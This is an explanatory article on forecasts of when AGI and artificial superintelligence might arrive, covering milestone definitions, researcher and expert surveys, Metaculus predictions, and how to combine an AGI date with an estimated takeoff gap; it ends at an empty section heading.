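# When might artificial superintelligence arrive? Estimates for 2027, for the next hundred years, and for the step from AGI to superintelligence

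## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people expect to come first, is AI about as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and forecasting sites publish dates and probabilities for both, and for the transition between them, which much of the literature calls "takeoff". The dates range from 2027 to the twenty-second century.

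Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. They add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

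### AGI, superintelligence and the trouble with one threshold

In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines rallied around the idea of AGI, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. They expected AGI to become ASI eventually because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI, and that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks today's models still fall short because a truly intelligent system would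 learn from far less data.

After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither offered a definition or a test, and no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

AGI is hard to define. For example, a definition would have to settle whether a system that proves famous theorems but cannot edit a video is an AGI. The video limitation is hypothetical, but the mathematical ability is no longer hard to imagine. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture.

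Whether a system that is worse than people at video editing counts as AGI depends on how many tasks the definition requires. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the bar at matching most human experts on "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", which a system can meet while failing at one task. A definition that requires "every task" excludes the system. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", so there the answer depends on how much of the economy's work resembles video editing. "Nearly all cognitive tasks" is also imprecise, because there is no agreed list of tasks, and video editing could count as one task or as fifty (cutting, pacing, colour, sound and so on). The system already beats the best mathematicians. If its weak skills are the last to reach human level, it will be superhuman at many other things by the time it qualifies as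 an AGI.

Real systems are uneven in this way, though their weaknesses keep changing. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, got an accomplished short video from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with a single prompt, but he found the model weak in taste and judgment. When he asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first produced an accurate but joyless website, and it identified the problem only after he complained. He settles on the term "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

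It also matters which system is being graded, because achievements spread over several systems do not make any one of them general. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from an internal model stronger than Astra, and that Astra only formalised and checked it.

### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters have mostly responded by naming narrower targets. The table lists the common ones, with the first five rows ordered from weaker to stronger. The last two rows come from surveys of AI researchers and do not fit neatly into that order.

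| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Weak AGI | A publicly announced system meets the forecasting site Metaculus's criteria for a "weakly general" AI |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can fully automate AI software research, making the human researchers obsolete |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
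| ASI | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines working without human help outperform people at every task, and at lower cost |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than humans |

Weak AGI matters mainly because so many people quote it. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence, so it counts from an early milestone. It was posted on Metaculus, where members of the public submit predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that a site like this must settle its questions by concrete, checkable criteria, which makes the target narrower and sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

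The next four rows belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) says the group has basically abandoned the term AGI in favour of these more precise concepts, though an August 2026 update labels some charts "AGI" and explains that it means TED-AI. Each milestone has a concrete test. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI. The main difference between the two is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. TED-AI has to work outside the AI company as well. Given a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare,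 it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

The definition of ASI needs more unpacking, because "twice the lead" means nothing without a unit. The AI Futures Project measures leads in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a population spreads around its middle. Writing s for a position on that scale, the condition is:

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

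Suppose the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. An ASI must then be eight standard deviations above that person, or twelve above the median. No real population contains anyone at that level, so the forecasters imagine sampling people without limit, for example from parallel Earths. Their "median professional" is also an idealisation, the middle performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, were professionally trained to do the task. This keeps the bar from shifting with the size and quality of each profession. The definition is exact on paper, but it is much less clear how anyone would check it in a laboratory, and the forecasters themselves describe their translation from AI research skill to general ability as very rough.

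The survey milestones come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. An ASI confined to computers could therefore exist before HLMI does if, for example, no robot could yet wire houses more cheaply than an electrician. The survey asked respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is the point, such as jury service.

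Respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047, but on full automation of labour only by 2116. The two events seem nearly the same, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much.

Specialists also confuse these labels. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI more weakly, as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues give that older definition when they discuss the 2023 results, although Grace and colleagues had asked about every task. Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the instruction about feasibility explicitly excludes.

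### One forecast, two claims

In a forecast published in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would likely arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Neither forecast is for ASI as their group defines it. Anything that passes the ASI test also passes the TED-AI test, so their chance of ASI before 2028 cannot exceed their chance of TED-AI and may be a good deal lower.

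The meaning of "superintelligence" can shift even within one discussion of a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the AI Futures Project's forecast, Mowshowitz (2026) writes of "superintelligence" that can fully automate AI research (SAR) "or even do all digital tasks (TED-AI)". A few lines later he worries that people are treating "full superintelligence 2027" as the baseline, which sounds like something stronger than either. If the word means SAR, a journalist could fairly report that the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence is likely in 2027, but if it means TED-AI, the same forecast gives roughly even odds.

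Something similar happened to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, on a podcast later that month. In the host's summary (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he expects superintelligence "next year". In the conversation, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. The summary replaced the automation of AI research with superintelligence and left out his uncertainty.

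One reason for this loose wording is Mowshowitz's argument that whoever has a SAR can use it to build better AIs, and so will quickly reach the rest. If he is right, the wording misdates superintelligence by a few months. But in the AI Futures Project's simulations, the passage from SAR to ASI takes months in some cases, while in others progress fizzles and needs more computing power to resume. In the slow cases, the error could be years.

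Forecasts can also differ in whether they predict when a system will exist or when it will matter. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. After American factories began to electrify, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but its effects on the economy may still lag, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The forecasts compared here are mostly about when a capability first exists, and outsiders may not learn of it until later.

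### Medians, percentiles and the most likely year

A sensible forecast spreads probability over many years instead of naming a single date. It is usually reported as the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date, which cannot fall as the date moves later. A percentile is the date at which this chance reaches a given level, such as 10% for the 10th percentile or 50% for the median. Someone who thinks a milestone will probably never happen has no median date.

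Eli Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder from the end of 2025 is now out of date, but it shows how to read percentiles. He put the 10th percentile at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. Subtracting these gives a 40% chance of arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2032, and another 40% between mid-2032 and 2085. There is also a 10% chance that it arrives before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it hasn't arrived by 2085. Quoting only "2032" would hide both the chance of arrival within about eighteen months of the forecast and the chance that it takes many decades.

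The lopsided shape also pulls the median away from the mode, which is the single most likely year, though even that year may be unlikely. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027*, their month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress, explaining that 2027 was their modal year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later.

### "By 2027"

"By 2027" can mean before the year starts or before it ends. As of early December 2026, the first deadline is less than four weeks away and the second almost thirteen months away. In October 2025 the Metaculus crowd's median date for weak AGI was 27 September 2027, which put the chance of weak AGI below one half by the start of 2027 and above one half by the end. Lifland and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "before 2028". Here "by 2027" means before 1 January 2028, unless a source clearly intends something else.

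The survey's "10% by 2027" for HLMI is less precise. Grace and colleagues worked in years from the time of asking, and their 50% date of 2047 is 24 years after 2023. The 10% date is therefore about four years after October 2023, which points to late 2027, though the method isn't precise to the month.

A clear date does not help if the event is vague. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to specify what that phrase would mean in practice before anyone could say what would prove the prediction wrong.

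### What will happen, or what would happen if nobody slowed down

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it estimates how fast AI could advance without one. An unconditional forecast must also allow for governments or companies choosing to hold back, and the two can differ by a lot.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a serious slowdown at 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. This adjustment matters in practice because the people publishing forecasts that assume no slowdown are also campaigning for one. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace frontier development. If they succeed, a late arrival will not show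 that their conditional forecast was wrong.

Older forecasts often leave the condition unstated. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then its forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so comparing them with its earlier ones takes some care. Researchers who answered the HLMI question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a broader condition that would seem to exclude both a devastating war and a sweeping ban on research. The question about full automation of labour included no such instruction.

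## How do a date for AGI and a gap combine into a date for superintelligence?

People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree by decades about superintelligence, because they expect different gaps between the two. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of today's disagreement about AI risk is similar, in that many people who aren't especially worried expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world. That gap differs from the one between AGI and ASI, but both are added to the AGI date in the same way.

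### Summing over AGI dates

Superintelligence exists by a given deadline if AGI arrives early enough for the gap to fit into the time that remains. How much time remains depends on when AGI arrives, so the calculation takes the possible AGI dates one at a time:

P(ASI by T) = Σₜ P(AGI arrives in period t) × P(gap fits into the time left before T | AGI arrives in period t)

The vertical bar means "given that". For each period before the deadline, the formula multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in that period by the chance that superintelligence then follows in the time left, and it adds up the results. Monthly periods give a more accurate answer than yearly ones because the time left varies less within each period.

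Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first half of 2027 and a 15% chance in the second half. If it arrives in the first half, between six and twelve months of the year remain, and she thinks the gap fits with probability 25%. If it arrives in the second half, less than six months remain, and she says 10%. Her chance of ASI by the end of 2027 is then

10% × 25% + 15% × 10% = 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%

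although her chance of AGI by the same date is 25%.

Multiplying 25% by the chance that the gap is shorter than a year, instead of doing the sum, gives too high a probability. It treats AGI as arriving on New Year's Day, when by her numbers it is more likely to arrive after June. If she puts the chance of a gap shorter than a year at one third, this shortcut gives about 8%, twice the right answer.

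The gap also has to start from the milestone that the date refers to. The Metaculus question about the wait for superintelligence counts from weak AGI. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, Eli Lifland estimated at the end of 2025 that there was a 30% chance of reaching ASI less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance of reaching it in less than three. Adding either gap to a date for TED-AI would count some of the time twice and put superintelligence too late.

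### If AGI comes early, is the gap shorter?

The formula uses the chance that the gap fits given AGI in a particular period, but published forecasts of the gap seldom take that form. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. But respondents had only to assume that human-level AI "will at some point exist", so the same answer had to cover AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2090. Using that 10% in a calculation for 2027 assumes that the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, mainly to show policymakers what their choices would change. Such questions would help here too, for example one about the chance of ASI before 2028 given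 AGI in June 2027.

The date of AGI probably does affect the gap. If AGI arrives in 2027, AI progress will have been very fast beforehand, and whatever made it fast is unlikely to stop once AGI arrives. If the invented forecaster takes this into account and raises her chances of a fit to 50% and 30%, without changing her AGI forecast, her figure for ASI by the end of 2027 becomes 10% × 50% + 15% × 30%, or 9.5%.

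In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, early automation also tends to go with faster progress afterwards. The simulations track the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. In the most explosive runs, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of that factor take less than about 70% as long as the one before. Only 17% of all runs were that explosive, compared with 35% of the runs that reached a milestone close to the Automated Coder in 2027. This difference partly reflects the modellers' own assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also argues that if full automation of AI research comes only by 2045, progress afterwards will probably be slower than if it had come early.

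New evidence can change the forecasts of both the AGI date and the gap. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive set of simulations had given this less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the runs that matched this figure, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. (Requiring the runs to match a lower estimate for May as well made the dates later.) In the matching runs, automation tends to have strong effects, which continue after the SAR arrives, so this evidence is a reason to shorten the gap as well as to move the AGI date earlier.

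An early AGI could also make a slow takeoff more likely. Perhaps AGI arrives early because companies have used up some easy gains, such as a leap in spending on chips that nobody can afford to repeat, or a training method that gives one large jump. Those gains would then be gone by the time AGI exists, and progress after that would be slow. With fits of 10% and 4%, the invented forecaster's answer drops to 1.6%. Kokotajlo, who isn't sure he believes the pattern in his own group's simulations, reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about late AGI. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he suggests that a long wait would let vast amounts of computing power accumulate, and that the first methods to reach AGI would use it inefficiently. That would leave a lot of room for quick improvement, so takeoff could be extremely fast.

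People disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff means an earlier AGI, probably because AI becomes useful well before AGI and speeds up the remaining work. Early AGI then goes with a long gap. But nobody knows how difficult AGI is to build, and the same post allows that explosive growth may need only modest abilities, in which case AGI comes soon and the takeoff is sudden. For 2027, the case for early AGI rests largely on signs that AI is already speeding up its own development, which favours a shorter gap.

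### A deadline next year and a deadline next century

The same AGI forecast gives a 1.6%, 4% or 9.5% chance of ASI by the end of 2027, depending only on the assumed gap. Even if AGI were certain to arrive during 2027, with the same 40:60 split between the two halves of the year, the chance of ASI by the end of the year would be only 16%. This uses the original estimates that the gap has a 25% chance of fitting into the rest of the year if AGI arrives in the first half, and a 10% chance if it arrives in the second.

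The gap between AGI and superintelligence has little effect on the chance of superintelligence within a hundred years. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in that time and, if it does, superintelligence has a 95% chance of following within the same hundred years. The chance of superintelligence is then about 86%. Lengthening a typical gap from one year to five hardly changes this, because nearly all the AGI dates leave decades to spare. A lower chance of AGI would reduce it, and so would a serious chance that the gap lasts for generations.

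Some experts have taken that last possibility seriously. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median probability given for superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, but only 50% among the most-cited AI authors. They answered long before today's language models, and many may have changed their minds. Still, anyone who agrees with the 50% estimate today has reason to hesitate before using 95%, especially for AGI that arrives late in the century.

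### Why medians do not add

Adding the median gap to the median date for AGI often gives a date for superintelligence that is too early. Suppose, in another invented case, that AGI arrives in two years with probability 60% and in twenty years with probability 40%. The gap is one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%, whatever the date of AGI. The medians are two years and one year, which add up to three. But superintelligence arrives within three years only if AGI takes two years and the gap is one year, and the chance of that is 60% × 60%, or 36%. There is a further 24% chance that AGI takes two years and the gap is ten, for a total of twelve years. The chance of superintelligence within twelve years is therefore 60%, which makes the median twelve years.

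The gap between AGI and superintelligence can't be shorter than zero, but it has no upper limit and could easily be thirty years longer than expected. The dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey are skewed toward later years for the same reason. When asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, respondents gave a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, because they couldn't choose a year in the past but could choose any year up to 5000.

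The result also depends on whether the gap is correlated with the AGI date. If the one-year gap always came with the early AGI and the ten-year gap with the late one, there would be a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives in three years, and the median time to superintelligence would equal the sum of the two medians.

The average date for superintelligence is the average date for AGI plus the average gap, even if the date and the gap are dependent, but the average gap may be infinite and therefore useless. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements to AI as arriving at random, at a rate that depends on how capable the AI already is. If the returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, capability grows without limit by some finite but random date. Otherwise it never does. Suppose a forecaster knows the returns are high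 enough, but can't rule out that they are only just high enough. For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t years then shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t halves the chance. This makes the average wait infinite, although the median is finite.

Getting closer to the event doesn't help much either, because the uncertainty in this model stays just as large relative to the time remaining, even with every parameter known. Li and colleagues say explicitly that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development, and real AI will not become infinitely capable. Their result is still a good reason to use the whole spread of possible gaps in the calculation instead of reducing it to one figure first.

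### The chance of never

AGI may never arrive, and if it does, superintelligence may never follow. These possibilities limit the probability that superintelligence arrives by any given date, however late. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance of ever arriving, and superintelligence a 70% chance of ever following it, has a median date for AGI and a median gap. But she gives superintelligence only a 49% chance (70% of 70%) of ever existing, so she has no median date for it.

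According to the AI Futures Project, at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo put a 6% probability on there being no AGI by 2050. That 6% includes both the possibility that AGI arrives later, such as in 2060, and the possibility that it never arrives. The distinction is irrelevant to a forecast about 2027, but it matters a good deal over a hundred years.

Leaving out "never" answers makes a forecast look earlier than it is. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely, 28 of their 170 respondents chose "never", and the averages exclude them. If the published median of 2075 also excludes them, it is the median of 142 answers. Counting the 28 as later than any named year would move the median to roughly the 60th percentile of those 142 answers.

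### Multiplying a long chain of steps

Some forecasters estimate probabilities for many more than two steps. The 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and arrived at 0.4%.

Critics call this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts the usual example, the statistician Nate Silver's estimate in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, which improves his chances at the last two.

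Steps towards superintelligence share causes in the same way. If three of them have to happen during 2027 and each has a 50% chance, multiplying them as if they were independent gives 12.5%. But the forecaster may say 50% because she can't tell whether she is in a fast world, where each step has a 90% chance, or a slow one, where each has 10%. The chance of all three is then ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³, or 36.5%. The first step still has a 50% chance, but once it has happened the world is probably fast, so the second has an 82% chance, and the third has 89% once the first two have happened.

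A commenter on the 2043 essay objected that not all of its steps were necessary. He compared its method to estimating the chance that five random quantities have an above-average sum by requiring each of them to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. In AI, much better algorithms could make up for expensive hardware. One of the essay's authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. This handles dependence correctly but doesn't answer the objection, because the product is still only the chance that every listed step happens.

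The reply also conceded that one step, training AI to do nearly every human task, was "heavily entangled" with the date of AGI. If AGI came in 2038, only about four years would remain for the training. The essay's single figure of 40% for that step must therefore be an average over many possible AGI dates. The gap has the same problem, and summing over AGI dates would address both.

Forecasters can easily mistake an optional step for a necessary one, which makes their estimates too low. In the AI Futures Project's simulations with Lifland's settings, better research taste was enough by itself to make each doubling faster than the last in only 38% of runs. A forecaster who treated that feedback loop as a requirement for a fast takeoff would put the chance of one at 38% at most. But 43% of the runs went from the Automated Coder to ASI in under three years, helped by a growing supply of chips.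 Lifland himself put the chance of this at 60%, partly because AI might also automate the design and production of hardware.

People also tend to choose moderate probabilities for each step, and the product of these shrinks quickly. Ten steps at 97% each give a combined probability of 74%, but ten at 90% give 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes, advises against staged estimates altogether. His advice is sensible for an estimate with ten steps but seems too strict for one with only two parts, a date and a gap.

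*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that counting routes instead of steps can produce the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If five routes to superintelligence each have a 15% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, that chance may be barely above 15%.

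## What do surveys and forecasting crowds say?

Most people who need a date for AGI, or an estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence, take it from a survey. AI researchers and a standing panel of experts give median dates for AGI around the middle of this century, though the researchers' median moves to early next century when the question is worded differently. The crowd on Metaculus predicts 2030. These groups disagree even more about the time from AGI to superintelligence.

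### AI researchers in 2023

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey to date in October 2023. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, found email addresses for 20,066 of the people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, about one in seven, took part. To keep the survey short, each person saw only some of the questions. The forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, therefore comes from 1,714 people, and the forecast for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, comes from 774.

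They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. A smaller survey in the summer of 2022 had put the 50% dates at 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The figure of 10% by 2027 is not the view of a typical researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the figure for any year is the mean of everyone's probabilities. If nine researchers in ten said 1% and the tenth said 91%, the mean would be 10%. The real answers are less extreme, but a minority with early dates does raise the early part of the curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski,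 2024) went back to the raw data. Respondents asked how long it would take for HLMI to become 10% likely gave a median of five years, which means 2028. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years gave a median of 10%, which puts the same probability at 2033.

The survey gave a random half of respondents probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, while the other half received years and gave probabilities. The two groups' answers differed throughout the survey. In the first group, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the second, the median answer was a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. Neither wording is obviously the right one. Asking for the year of a 50% chance assumes that the chance will eventually get that high, which may encourage early dates. Respondents who doubt this can give a low number when asked for a probability.

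Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Among the people who gave probabilities, the median was 50% for HLMI within forty years but only 10% for full automation of labour within fifty. One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before the question about full automation, respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That brings the hardest cases to mind more than the phrase "every task" does. The HLMI question also told people to assume no major disruption to science, but this could explain most of the 69-year difference only if researchers expected a great deal of disruption. The difference was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't specific to one sample.

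Answers to a separate question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this projection covers one area at a time and assumes a constant pace.

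Adamczewski pools answers to the task and occupation questions and takes the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean. He gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which eases the concern about bias in who replied but does not address bias in who becomes an AI researcher in the first place. The forecast moves by seven decades when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks", so it is weak evidence for either date and better evidence that researchers as a group had no settled view in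 2023.

Newer survey results have been slow to appear. In July 2025, Katja Grace said that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", replying to a forum thread that asked for more recent surveys (AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). People writing in 2026 were still quoting the 2023 figures.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a more recent source, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

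For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when that would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

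News reports tend to leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does and, given that, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s. Multiplying two panel medians is only a rough guide to what any one panellist thinks. Also, the question is about when a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

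This milestone is easier than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but harder because it needs a product on the market. Including "every" occupation also makes it demanding for a system with uneven skills. Even so, it is well short of superintelligence. The panel came closest to addressing superintelligence when it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the top level, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans, and a 35% chance to the level comparable to electricity.

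*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So an expert who says 2050 would usually not be shocked by 2040, and another expert may well have said 2040.

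Among the 264 panellists who answered the impact question in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating rose for both experts and superforecasters, and rose more for superforecasters. AI has since progressed faster than some of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems by 2040. AI systems helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, according to VentureBeat. In the spring of 2026, panellists also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures AI abilities, put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

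### Metaculus and the groups with earlier dates

Metaculus asks about two kinds of AGI. For weak AGI, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a single system has to manage tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as answering SAT mathematics questions from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain how it works. The question about "general AI", which Barnett (2020) posed in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, demands much more, including a long conversation with judges trying to identify the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition for requiring general robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

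| Date of snapshot | Median for weak AGI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | not recorded | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about fifty years away. According to Metaculus, it had fallen to 2030 by February 2025. It then moved out to 2033 before moving earlier again. The latest change was abrupt, since Metaculus still showed 2033 in June 2026. Well-known individual forecasters followed a similar path. FutureSearch (2026), which tracks their published dates, found that most of those who changed their forecasts during 2025 moved them later, and that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

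In the latest snapshot, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters put the lower and upper quartiles for the arrival of weak AGI at September 2026 and November 2029. About 1,900 forecasters put the quartiles for general AI at March 2028 and October 2036. These forecasts give weak AGI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and general AI less than a one-in-four chance.

Other groups also expect AGI early, but there is reason to think each is unrepresentative. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for an even chance of AGI. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think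 AGI is very far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. People who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and they would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk.

National security professionals should be less prone to this bias. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Most expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, one of the researchers writes in the think tank's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. This suggests that belief in short timelines has spread beyond people who build AI or campaign about it, but the sample is small and "AGI-like"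 is a vague term.

### How long do they expect the gap to be?

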